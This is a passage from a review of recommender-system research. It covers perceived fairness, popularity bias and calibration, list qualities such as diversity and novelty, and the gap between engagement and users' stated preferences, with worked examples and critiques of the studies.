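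The right response to low trust depends on its cause. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners about the recommenders on Chinese platforms for local services such as restaurants and travel. The practitioners had tried to protect privacy and make the systems trustworthy, but the users considered those efforts insufficient. The companies needed to change the systems if the users were right, or give people a way to check the protections if these were sound but invisible. Interviews can't show which was the case, because that requires testing the systems themselves.

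## What do users count as fair, and how is perceived fairness measured?

Perceived fairness is a person's judgement that a system's results or procedures are fair. It differs from a fairness metric, which researchers calculate from the recommendations without asking users. The two can give different results. Netflix seemed dishonest to some users because it kept pushing its own productions, but a metric might have shown that those titles got no more space than viewers' tastes justified.

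"Fair" is a vague word to put in a questionnaire. A subscriber who calls a film service unfair might mean that other people get better recommendations, that the service favours its own films, that it insulted her, or that it doesn't explain how it works. Workplace researchers have long treated these as separate complaints.

### Four kinds of justice

Research on organisations distinguishes four types of justice: distributive (outcomes), procedural (procedures), interpersonal (personal treatment) and informational (information). The organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt published a widely used scale for all four in 2001. Employees answer questions about a decision, such as a pay rise, and about the manager who made it. The right-hand column gives invented complaints about a film service.

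| Kind of justice | What a typical item in Colquitt's scale asks | A matching complaint about a film service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distributive | Is the outcome justified, given your performance? | "People who like blockbusters get good recommendations, and I get poor ones" |
| Procedural | Are the procedures free of bias? | "It ranks its own productions above better films" |
| Interpersonal | Did the manager treat you with respect? | "It keeps offering me weight-loss programmes" |
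| Informational | Did the manager explain the procedures thoroughly? | "It never tells me why it picked these films" |

A service can do well on one kind of fairness and badly on another. If it explained that it puts its own productions first, a subscriber might give it full marks for information and very low marks for procedure.

The distributive item is the hardest to adapt to recommender systems. An employee can compare a pay rise with the work that earned it, but a subscriber hasn't earned her recommendations in the same sense. She could compare them with her own taste, with what other subscribers get, or with the effort she put into rating films, and she might judge their fairness differently depending on which comparison she makes.

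The interpersonal item is useful even for software because it covers complaints that questions about bias and explanations would miss. For example, Shannon, the career counsellor in Bucher's study who kept seeing advertisements for wrinkle cream, was complaining about how Facebook treated her.

### What the questionnaires leave out

Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, adapted items from this tradition to software that decides on loans. Their procedural items include "Those procedures are free of bias", and their informational items cover whether the system explains its procedures thoroughly. They did not measure distributive or interpersonal justice.

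Shin's surveys of algorithmic services, including the one in which Shin and Park linked fairness to trust, measure fairness with questions about non-discrimination and accuracy, which are both mainly procedural. They measure transparency separately, so a company that explains nothing could still get a high fairness score. When respondents are asked whether a music service discriminates, it is also unclear whether they are thinking of listeners like themselves or of musicians.

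Respondents to a questionnaire from Bangladesh judge five everyday situations (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*). In one, a ride-sharing app charges the respondent 320 taka and a friend 250 taka for the same journey. The others concern beauty filters, YouTube advertisements, educational recommendations and the cultural values in a language model's answers.

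| | Loan questionnaire | Shin's surveys | Bangladeshi questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes | No | Partly, through non-discrimination | Yes, such as paying more than a friend |
| Procedures | Yes | Yes | Partly, such as using personal data to set prices |
| Personal treatment | No | No | Partly, such as advertisements that stereotype |
| Information | Yes | As a separate construct | Mostly whether explanations would help |
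| Fairness to providers | No | Not separately | No |

Asking about concrete situations makes it clearer what people are judging and lets researchers change one detail at a time. Rasel and colleagues ask how fair a 20% price rise is when the passenger urgently needs to get to hospital, and how fair it is when the passenger is making a casual visit. Responses to a general item such as "the app is fair" would not show any difference between the two.

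The wording causes problems, though. The education scenario includes the criticism that the recommendations ignored cultural and regional needs, which gives respondents a strong reason to answer "unfair". Respondents are then asked whether it is fair to recommend different content to different people for the same topic. That is what personalisation means, and someone could approve of it in general while objecting to this example. After the ride-sharing question, everyone is asked why the pricing is unfair, with "I think this is fair" as the last option.

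Most of the questions are also single items, and many allow only a yes or no answer. The questionnaire can show which situations bother people most, but it doesn't give a score for perceived fairness that researchers could check for consistency. Rasel and colleagues were still collecting responses when they published it.

### Why fairness and trust scores rise together

In Schoeffer and colleagues' pilot experiment, 58 people read about loan applicants whom an automated system had rejected. They then rated the system's procedures (procedural fairness), its explanations (informational fairness) and its trustworthiness. Trustworthiness correlated at 0.78 with procedural fairness and at 0.72 with informational fairness. The two kinds of fairness correlated with each other at 0.47.

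A correlation of 0.78 means that the two sets of scores share about 60% of their variance (0.78 squared). Fairness and trust overlap as concepts, as AX and trust do, since few people would call a system both biased and honest. A survey that finds a strong link between them may therefore be measuring much the same opinion twice, though people may well trust a system because they consider it fair, as the Algorithm Acceptance Model assumes.

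### Unfair to whom?

None of the three questionnaires has separate questions about providers, the people or firms whose items a system recommends, such as film studios, musicians and sellers. A recommender can treat some users, or some providers, worse than others, and the same fault often causes both problems.

A common fault is *popularity bias*, the tendency to recommend popular items more often than users' tastes justify. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) compared users with low, medium and high interest in popular items across three datasets. Users with low interest received the lists that least matched their past tastes. The bias can also differ by gender. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports tests of personalised music algorithms in which all but one intensified the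 bias for female users.

To measure unfairness between users, researchers have to decide which errors matter. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes several options. Suppose the film service predicts ratings out of five, and its predictions are half a star too high for men and half a star too low for women. *Absolute unfairness* is the difference in the size of the two groups' errors, regardless of direction, so here it is zero. *Underestimation unfairness* is the difference in how much the service underrates films for each group. Here it is above zero, because the service underrates films only for women, who may therefore never see films they would have enjoyed. This measure suits cases where a missed recommendation does more harm than an unwanted one.

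Neither group could detect this from their own home pages, because a woman who gets dull recommendations can't tell whether men get better ones.

Providers compete mainly for exposure, meaning how often the system shows their items. A recommender based only on what each user will like tends to give a few providers most of the exposure. A platform can guarantee every provider a minimum amount of exposure, but users may then get less suitable recommendations.

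Earlier theoretical work had suggested that this guarantee could be met without making recommendations worse for users. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, illustrate the idea with 1,000 listeners, ten artists and one recommended song per listener. Each artist can reach 100 listeners while everyone gets their first choice, but only if each artist is the favourite of exactly 100 people. A lower guarantee would allow tastes to be less evenly divided.

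Real services recommend several items at a time. Seputis and colleagues used three datasets to calculate how much guaranteeing exposure reduces the relevance of users' recommendations. The reduction was close to zero with one recommendation per user, but with ten, the strictest guarantee reduced relevance by 15–25%. This is probably because ten slots per listener create ten times as much exposure to share out, so a little-known artist soon runs out of listeners who would like her music and has to be recommended to people who wouldn't.

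These figures are based on predicted relevance and on the assumption that every place in a list gets equal attention. They can't show whether users would notice the loss, or accept it if they knew the reason.

### What users say about fairness to providers

Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, interviewed 30 students at an American university about this trade-off. Half were in computing or related fields. When asked how recommendations could be unfair, very few said they had thought about fairness to providers. One said, "I don't think I've thought about it as much from a seller's perspective", then reasoned that newcomers on Amazon or Spotify probably start at a disadvantage.

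After a short discussion of how recommenders affect providers, many participants said fairness to providers was important. Most were still unsure how it would change their own recommendations.

The interviewers then used the example of Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers who have little access to ordinary credit. If Kiva used a recommender, the borrowers would be the providers, and those it rarely showed might not get their loans. Many participants wanted to know why borrowers in a particular region were underfunded and what good a loan there would do.

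Some were uneasy about a system that would steer them towards such borrowers without their knowledge. One called it "manipulative in some sort of way" and suggested giving a short explanation, then showing the whole list without singling anyone out. Several wanted to choose for themselves between a fairer list and a more personal one.

The interviews are good evidence that users don't spontaneously think about fairness to providers, but weaker evidence that they would give anything up for it. The participants learned about the issue from researchers who clearly cared about it, and nobody had to accept worse recommendations. Users are also more likely to support provider fairness on Kiva, because people go there to help strangers, whereas someone looking for a film mostly wants a good film.

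*Computational Versus Perceived Popularity Miscalibration in Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Escobedo and colleagues, 2023) summarises another set of interviews with 30 people, which suggests that views on fairness depend on the example people consider. Participants wanted more fairness to providers and less accuracy when they considered cases where personalisation harmed particular people.

Providers have more reason to care about fairness, but they can't see much either. Fedorova and colleagues note that many creators from marginalised groups say platforms suppress their work or recommend it unfairly. A musician can usually see how many people played her song but not how often the system ranked it too low to show, so she can't easily tell an unfair ranking from a small audience.

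More exposure doesn't guarantee providers a better result, because users still decide what to choose. *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations* (Alves, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of a hiring platform in which an algorithm that favoured job seekers from underrepresented groups was effective only in some circumstances.

### Matching the list to the user's history

*Calibrating* recommendations is one way to reduce popularity bias without ignoring individual taste. It means matching the mix of categories in the list to the mix in the user's history. The computer scientist Harald Steck introduced the term "calibrated recommendations" in 2018. In his example, someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get a list of about 70% romances and 30% action films. The categories can also be levels of popularity or budget, which is how calibration became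 a tool for fairness.

da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, surveyed 53 papers on the method. Most of them follow Steck in measuring the mismatch with a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

miscalibration = sum over categories of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is a category's share of the user's history, q is its share of the list, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a category is missing from the list, q is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The software therefore "smooths" q, usually by adding 99% of the category's real share of the list to 1% of p.

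Take a subscriber whose history is 70% blockbusters and 30% small films. For a list of ten blockbusters, the smoothed share of blockbusters is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.997, and that of small films is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. The miscalibration is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.997) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.003) = −0.25 + 1.38 = 1.13

| Blockbusters in the list | Small films in the list | Miscalibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
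| 10 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |

Replacing a single blockbuster removes almost 90% of the miscalibration. The formula penalises a missing category much more heavily than an underrepresented one.

To build a calibrated list, the software typically takes the 100 or so items with the highest predicted relevance. It adds them to an empty list one at a time, each time choosing the item that gives the highest value of

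(1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × miscalibration

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the user's mix of categories counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (nothing else counts). Suppose λ is 0.5 and the list already holds nine blockbusters. A tenth blockbuster with a predicted relevance of 0.9 would gain 0.45 for relevance and lose 0.57 as a penalty, for a net score of −0.12. A small film with a predicted relevance of 0.6 would gain 0.30 and lose 0.07, for a net score of 0.23, so it gets the place. It would be chosen even if its predicted relevance were zero. The result depends heavily on λ and on the scale of the relevance scores, so engineers have to tune λ for their own service.

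Researchers also have to decide what counts as popular. In their film study, Alves and colleagues put 108 of 7,976 films in the most popular category because those 108 accounted for about a fifth of all ratings. A different cutoff would have given the same list a different score.

It is debatable whether calibration makes a recommender fairer. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of the field, points out that a system that gave everyone poorly calibrated lists would probably seem mediocre rather than unfair. Calibration is more plausibly a matter of fairness when some users get worse lists than others, as people with little interest in popular items do.

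Calibration has limited benefit for providers because it gives small films only as much space as users have given them in the past, which may be very little. If most people watch blockbusters, calibrated lists will be mostly blockbusters. If they watched blockbusters partly because an earlier recommender kept suggesting them, the calibrated lists will preserve that bias.

### Do users notice a fairer list?

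Alves and colleagues tested calibration on 500 people, most of them members of a Brazilian book-review site. Participants rated at least seven films, received ten recommendations, picked one to watch in future and answered a questionnaire. Researchers randomly assigned them to six groups: two got a standard list, two got lists calibrated by popularity, and two got lists calibrated by production budget. One group in each pair also saw a notice above the list, which did not mention fairness but said that the list might include lesser-known films, films with smaller budgets, or both.

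Alves and colleagues had trouble making the lists different enough. In a pilot with 365 people, calibration changed fewer than one film in ten, and the groups barely differed in their answers. The researchers had tuned the method on data from MovieLens, whose users mostly favour blockbusters, while the pilot participants had broader tastes. They retuned it for the main study, where it replaced about two films in ten.

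People were willing to choose the films that calibration had added, which made up about 21% of the calibrated lists and 18–21% of the choices. Participants with calibrated lists also rated their recommendations as highly as the other participants did.

The fairness ratings are harder to interpret. The table shows average agreement with two statements, out of 7, for the 430 people who completed the questionnaire and passed an attention check.

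| List | Notice | "The recommendations made by the system were generally fair" | "The recommended movies are well-known and popular" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | No | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| Standard | Yes | 6.12 | 5.99 |
| Calibrated by popularity | No | 5.97 | 5.46 |
| Calibrated by popularity | Yes | 5.76 | 5.66 |
| Calibrated by budget | No | 5.53 | 5.84 |
| Calibrated by budget | Yes | 5.98 | 5.65 |

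Alves and colleagues conclude that calibration did not measurably affect perceived fairness unless the system provided an explanation. The results for the budget groups fit this conclusion, but those for the popularity groups don't. People who got the popularity-calibrated list without an explanation rated it significantly fairer and less popular than the standard list, so at least some of them seem to have noticed the change without being told.

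Participants gave the highest fairness rating to the standard, uncalibrated list when a notice told them it might include lesser-known films. The notice alone made the list seem fairer. This difference, 0.42 standard deviations, was one of the two largest in the study.

All of these differences are tentative. The researchers compared the groups on 15 questions and found significant differences on two, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.01. Even if the groups did not really differ, 15 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 54% chance of producing at least one significant result. Neither p-value would pass a strict correction for 15 tests. More than 95% of the participants were women, and most were young.

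Budget calibration was also an odd test of fairness to small studios. To learn participants' tastes, the researchers had shown them films chosen to span a range of budgets, and many participants liked expensive ones. Calibration therefore often added higher-budget films. Few of the added films that participants chose were low-budget, so there may have been little extra fairness for them to notice.

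Other experiments disagree about how visible popularity bias is. Lesota and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 170 people rarely noticed it in music recommendations. In their own study, however, 56 people could clearly tell apart lists made by different algorithms. Each person saw five personalised lists of ten songs and rated how far they agreed that each list contained "a lot of popular items". The average rating ranged from 2.1 out of 5, for an algorithm designed to pick obscure songs, to 4.3.

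This conflicts less with Alves and colleagues' findings than it might seem to. Lesota's participants compared five lists and knew from the question what to look for. In the film study, each person saw only one list, which is much closer to using a real service.

Lesota and colleagues also checked whether these perceptions agreed with miscalibration as computed by the Jensen–Shannon measure, which is related to the formula above and always lies between 0 and 1.

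| What participants reported | Correlation with computed miscalibration |
| --- | --- |
| The list contains a lot of popular items | 0.44 |
| Number of songs too popular or too unpopular for their taste | 0.32 |
| The list matches my preferences | 0.03 |
| The list contains a lot of unpopular items | −0.10 |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant. The measure therefore agrees moderately well with people's sense that a list is too mainstream, but it is a very poor indicator of whether they like the list.

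However, the strongest correlation doesn't quite concern miscalibration, because a fan of chart music could correctly agree that a list contains a lot of popular songs even when it matches her history perfectly. The question about songs being too popular or unpopular for the user's own taste is closer to miscalibration, but its correlation was weaker. The result for unpopular items is also uncertain, because the researchers left out of this analysis the algorithm that picked obscure songs, whose lists were the most likely to seem unpopular. They excluded it because too few people knew enough of its songs to judge them.

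Noticing does not lead people to choose differently either. In *Perceptions of Fairness and its Impact on User Choices in Music Recommendation* (Khan, Herder and colleagues, 2026), 28 people in the Netherlands ranked 20 songs by personal preference. They later saw their rankings again, with labels showing, for example, which songs were by women or had links to LGBTQ+ culture. They could then change their rankings, but 24 changed nothing.

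Khan and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to stick to commitments. A simpler explanation is that the task was to rank songs by taste, and learning that a singer belongs to an underrepresented group doesn't change how her song sounds. Keeping the old order also took no effort. The study shows that labels are unlikely to change how people rank songs they already know, but labels might have more influence on which unfamiliar song someone tries first.

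Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, tested popularity calibration on a live service with a large number of users for almost four months. It reduced popularity bias while maintaining users' interest and engagement. If fairer lists keep users just as engaged, a company may have less reason to reject them, even if users don't notice the change.

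### What people mean when they tick "fair"

Alves and colleagues also asked participants, in an open question, what would make a film recommender fair or unfair. Many couldn't say. Most of those who could said that a fair system matched their personal taste, and one added that it should consider their mood. A smaller number thought about fairness to the films. One wrote, "Fairness is compromised if suggestions are limited to films from major studios".

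The next two questions were about whether it was fair for a system to occasionally recommend less popular or lower-budget films. Average agreement was about 6.5 out of 7, which Alves and colleagues take as confirmation that popularity and budget can matter to users' sense of fairness. But these statements are easy to agree with, since hardly anyone would call it unfair to recommend a small film occasionally. The open answers are better evidence of what people think about unprompted, and they mostly concern accuracy.

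If users call a list fair when it suits them, a fairness rating partly measures satisfaction. Self-interest also affects how people judge more serious decisions. In a study cited by Rasel and colleagues, people rated an algorithm as fairer when its decision favoured them, even when they had read that it was biased against certain groups. A recommender could therefore get a high average fairness score from a satisfied majority while serving a minority badly.

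### What this means for metrics and questionnaires

A metric and a rating can differ without either being wrong, because they draw on different information. Someone computing a metric can compare thousands of lists, while a user sees only her own. She can tell that it is full of blockbusters, but not whether other people get better lists or how many small studios never appear in anyone's. Unchanged fairness ratings therefore don't prove that calibration failed.

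A metric can't stand in for users' opinions. In the worked example, replacing one blockbuster with a small film reduced the miscalibration from 1.13 to 0.15, though a subscriber might not notice a change to one film in ten. A company that wants users to perceive a difference has to test how large a change must be for them to notice it, as Alves and colleagues found in their pilot.

Users' fairness ratings can't replace metrics either. Users rated the standard list with a notice highest for fairness, so a company that aimed only at perceived fairness could add a reassuring notice without changing its algorithm. Checking or independently auditing the lists would show that they hadn't changed.

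Questionnaires could also do more to find out what users are able to judge. Schoeffer and colleagues asked respondents whether they had enough information to decide if the procedures were fair. They counted the answer towards the informational fairness score, but the question would be a useful first one in any survey of perceived fairness. Someone who answers "no" and then rates a service 6 out of 7 for fairness is probably expressing general goodwill towards the service.

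It would also help to say whose treatment is in question and to separate what people notice from how they judge it. The film service could replace "The recommendations are fair" with statements like these, each with "I can't tell" as a possible answer:

- "My list includes films from small studios" (noticing)
- "Small studios get a fair chance of appearing in people's lists" (fairness to providers)
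- "The service works as well for people with my tastes as for other people" (fairness between users)

Many subscribers would probably choose "I can't tell" for the last two. Researchers could then show them two lists side by side, as FeedVis did with Facebook posts, and ask again. In *User-Driven Fairness in Music Recommendations*, Khan, Nieuwkoop and Masthoff (2025) let listeners adjust the popularity, artist gender, nationality and genre diversity of their recommendations. In 42 sessions, perceived fairness rose substantially. The listeners could see how each setting changed their own lists, but not how it affected the musicians.

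## Which qualities of the recommendations matter to users?

When Alves and colleagues asked people what would make a film recommender fair, most of those who could answer said it should match their taste. But ten films can each match a person's taste and still make a poor list if they are all sequels or the person has already seen them. Researchers therefore study several qualities of a list separately. The questions in the last column are invented examples.

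| Quality | What it means | One way to compute it | One way to ask about it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The items suit the user | Share of the list that appears in a hidden part of the user's record | "These films match my interests" |
| Novelty | The user did not know the items | Average popularity of the items (lower is more novel) | "I had not heard of most of these films" |
| Serendipity | The items are surprising and welcome | Number of items the user liked that a list of bestsellers would have missed | "I found something good that I would never have looked for" |
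| Diversity | The items differ from one another | Total similarity of all pairs of items (lower is more diverse) | "The list covers a wide range of my interests" |
| Length | How many items there are | A count | "It was hard to choose" |

### Accuracy on past data

Engineers test accuracy without asking users by hiding part of each user's record and checking whether the software can recover it. Suppose a reader has rated 20 books. The software is given 15 of them and recommends ten others, two of which are among the hidden five. *Precision*, the share of recommended books that were among the hidden ones, is 2/10, or 20%. *Recall*, the share of hidden books that were recommended, is 2/5, or 40%.

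Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, compared two kinds of collaborative filtering on 10,339 members of BookCrossing, a site for exchanging books. The user-based kind matches readers with similar tastes, and the item-based kind matches books that the same people tend to like. Their precision was almost identical, at 3.69% and 3.64%.

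Only about one recommended book in 27 was in the hidden part, but readers might have liked many of the others. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (Tian, 2020) points out that a good recommendation the user had never heard of is missing from past data, so it can't count as a success in the test. In Tian's simulations, this sometimes made a program that recommends popular items look better than a perfect personalised one.

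The test also did not detect a difference that readers noticed when Ziegler and colleagues showed them the actual lists. The readers rated the user-based recommendations clearly higher. Such mismatches may be common, since *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) reports that only a few studies have found that tests on past data predict the results of live experiments or user studies.

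### Novelty and serendipity

Ziegler and colleagues explain why novelty matters with the example of a supermarket that recommends bananas to everyone. The recommendation could usually be right, but it would be useless because shoppers already know about bananas. The average popularity of the recommended items is a rough measure of novelty because it depends on what other people know. A horror fan, for example, may have already seen every obscure film on her list.

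Users don't always welcome novelty. In *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues (2014) asked people to compare film lists from three common algorithms. People were less satisfied with lists that seemed more novel, but more satisfied with lists that seemed more diverse. Novelty may have lowered satisfaction because people judging an unfamiliar recommender look for films they know, to check that it suits their taste. After six months of use, the same familiar titles might be unhelpful.

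Serendipity is harder to study because a recommendation has to be both surprising and welcome, and people often can't tell whether a book is welcome until they have read it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest average popularity as a simple measure of serendipity too, but it would give an obscure novel a top score even if the novel were terrible.

Users' own accounts provide some evidence that they value serendipity. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held seven workshops with 21 social media users who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants disliked feeds that ignored their mood, but they didn't want every post to match it, because an unexpected post sometimes showed them that somebody else had been through the same thing.

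### Diversity

*Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) uses the term pigeonholing for users' sense of being stuck with a small range of items much like their past viewing. Someone who watches a few home improvement videos, for instance, may soon be offered little else.

Ziegler and colleagues measured how narrow a list was by adding up the similarity of every pair of books in it. If a list has two Hermann Hesse novels with a similarity of 0.9, and a travel book with a similarity of 0.1 to each novel, the total is 1.1. Replacing one novel with a history book that has a similarity of 0.2 to both remaining books reduces the total to 0.5.

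To make a list more diverse, their program started with the 50 most relevant books and kept the first. It then filled the other nine places one at a time, ranking the remaining books by relevance and by how different they were from those already chosen. The book with the lowest combined score got the place:

score = (1 − d) × relevance rank + d × difference rank

The weight d sets how much diversity counts. With d at 0.4, another Hesse novel that ranks 2nd for relevance and 30th for difference scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 30 = 13.2. A travel book that ranks 12th for relevance and 3rd for difference scores 8.4, and it goes in first because its score is lower.

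In the survey, 2,125 BookCrossing members each saw one list of ten books, made by one of the two algorithms with d set at one of six levels from 0 to 0.9. As d rose, people gave the individual books lower ratings. But their ratings of the item-based list as a whole went up, peaking at 0.4, where no more than three of the ten books had changed on average. At 0.9, they rated the list lower than the original. Diversifying the user-based lists had no measurable effect on overall ratings.

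This is modest support for diversity, since the peak passed only a loose statistical test (p < 0.1, where 0.05 is usual). Ziegler and colleagues suspected that item-based filtering is especially prone to repetition, and Amazon was recommending only Robert Heinlein books to one of them, so diversifying may have helped those lists more than it would help others. The fall in ratings for individual books is also a little uncertain. The survey coded "already read" as 5, above the top interest rating of 4, so familiar books may have raised the averages.

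People also hardly noticed extra diversity beyond a certain point. Readers of the item-based lists saw a much wider range of interests at 0.3 than at 0, but the range they saw barely widened above 0.3, even though the computed diversity kept rising. A company that computed diversity without asking users about it could therefore keep making its recommendations less relevant to add variety that users don't notice.

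### How many recommendations?

A longer list gives people more to choose from, but it can also cause *choice overload*, where choosing becomes harder and people are less satisfied with what they chose. This can cancel out the appeal of a longer list, as it did in the film-choice experiment by Knijnenburg and colleagues described earlier.

Everyone in that experiment had to pick a film, whereas shoppers can leave without buying. *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* describes a field experiment in which researchers varied the number of products recommended to 1.6 million customers of an online shop. As the number grew, the chance that a customer bought one of them first rose and then fell. Up to 64% of the fall came from customers who did not click on any product. Since these customers opened no product pages, the long list itself seems to have put them off, rather than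 the effort of comparing pages.

Similarity between items can contribute to overload, as can the length of the list. Twenty similar thrillers may be harder to choose from than twenty films of different kinds, because they differ less. In *Using latent features diversification to reduce choice difficulty in recommendation lists*, Willemsen, Knijnenburg and colleagues (2011) varied the diversity of a list while controlling its overall attractiveness, to isolate the effect of diversity.

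### Can engagement show what people want?

Choice overload is less of a problem in a feed, where the next video may start without the user choosing anything. The user may instead watch more than she wanted to.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might see the bowl and refill it, although the guest would prefer the host to take it away. The paper models a person as having an impulsive side, which reacts to the item in front of it, and a considered side, which thinks ahead. It treats the considered side's preferences as what the person really wants. A recommender trained on clicks and watch time can't tell which side produced them.

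An example with invented numbers illustrates the model. A woman opens a video app wanting to watch ten videos on average. Each video she wants is worth 1.5 to her and takes time she values at 1, so ten give her a net benefit of 5. Once she has had enough, any further video is worth nothing to her. But after each video there is a probability p that her impulsive side plays the next one before she can decide to stop. On average, this adds p/(1 − p) unwanted videos.

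| Version of the app | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| More compulsive (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Better videos (p = 0.5) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 |

Both changes raise the total from 11 videos to 14, so the company would record the same viewing time for each, but one change makes her worse off and the other better off. If the company raised p further, to 0.9, she could expect nine unwanted videos and a net loss of 4. She would then decide, on reflection, not to open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes quit suddenly.

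The company in this model wants its users to be happy, so the problem does not depend on greed. Some impulsive viewing is harmless, just as a host can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad. The model shows how engagement could mislead a company, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

### Twitter's ranking and users' stated preferences

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

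The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
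| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

People preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so engagement was of some use as a guide. But the preference was tiny, even though Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, the algorithm did worse than showing the latest posts.

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the same roughly 20 tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. The tweets in this feed were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's selection, and made readers happier.

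The feed was less partisan almost entirely because, as a side effect, it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' opinions of the other side were not significantly better than with Twitter's feed.

With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. These results are only a rough guide to how such a feed would work in practice, because a platform would have thousands of tweets to choose from, possibly including more civil ones from the other side.

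### Feeds that people curate

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. In a survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react naturally. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources but didn't engage with them more.

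In interviews, each participant chose one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative, and built that person a feed from 15 posts. The researchers then showed participants the same posts ranked by total engagement. The feeds people had built resembled this ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, and participants were generally more satisfied with their own. One called the engagement feed a "war zone". But four people built feeds much like the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, thinking as a company would, and two because they couldn't tell which news sources were reliable.

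Unlike the stated-preference feeds on Twitter, these feeds included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement feed. The difference probably arose because Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim's participants decided what somebody else ought to see and didn't have to read the feed.

The comparison also favoured the curated feeds, because participants had made them, while the engagement feed was not personalised and so was cruder than a real one. The researchers had excluded four people who showed no gap between what they wanted and what they engaged with. The test for a gap was easy to meet, since participants only had to engage with a low-quality post after giving that type of post no more than one coin, when the average was 1.25. The study is better evidence of what young people think a good feed should contain than of how many are unhappy with theirs.

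### Entangled feeds

Milton and colleagues' workshops suggest how the gap between engagement and satisfaction feels to users. The researchers describe six forms of *entanglement*, their term for when users cannot connect what they do, how the feed changes and how they feel as a result.

| Form | The user's problem |
| --- | --- |
| Hiding | She can't find any feature that does what she wants |
| Guessing | Several features might do it, and she has to try them |
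| Flattening | One action, such as watching, stands for several different intentions |
| Dangling | She uses a feature and sees no change |
| Overloading | One action has several effects, some of them unwanted |
| Disempowering | The feed changes or continues without her doing anything |

Flattening is the problem most like the potato chip example. One participant, who described "reveling in self-hatred" after getting drawn into watching, said that platforms can't tell whether someone watching a video is "satisfied or enraged by it". Overloading can follow from a sincere click. After liking a single psychology quote, one participant found her timeline full of inspirational quotes.

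These accounts are good evidence of distress but weaker evidence of what the software did, because the researchers worked from notes and participants' designs and did not examine anyone's feed. Some participants believed that platforms treat every interaction as approval. This is not true of X, whose published code gives negative weights to reports and "not interested", but those weights do little for someone who is upset by a post and keeps watching without using either option.

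### Why not just ask people?

Stated preferences can also mislead, because people may describe the person they would like to be. A subscriber who tells a film service that she wants documentaries, then watches comedies every evening, may be giving in to impulse, or she may have given the answer that sounded better. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people's considered preferences are the right ones, but a survey answer isn't necessarily considered. Kim and colleagues had participants curate for fictional users partly to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, but this made the answers a weaker guide to what participants wanted for themselves.

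Preferences can also be vague or change from day to day, and asking users about every post would exhaust them. Platforms therefore have far more data on clicks than on opinions. The video app mentioned earlier attached a satisfaction question to only about 0.5% of views. People who answer may also differ from those who don't.

A company can still use a few users' answers to interpret its much larger record of behaviour. The film service might ask some subscribers the next morning whether they were glad they had watched. If they usually were after long evenings of drama but not after long evenings of reality television, the service could give viewing time less weight when ranking reality shows. It would still have to decide how to treat subscribers who keep watching despite repeatedly saying they weren't glad they had.

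## Do explanations raise trust and perceived fairness?

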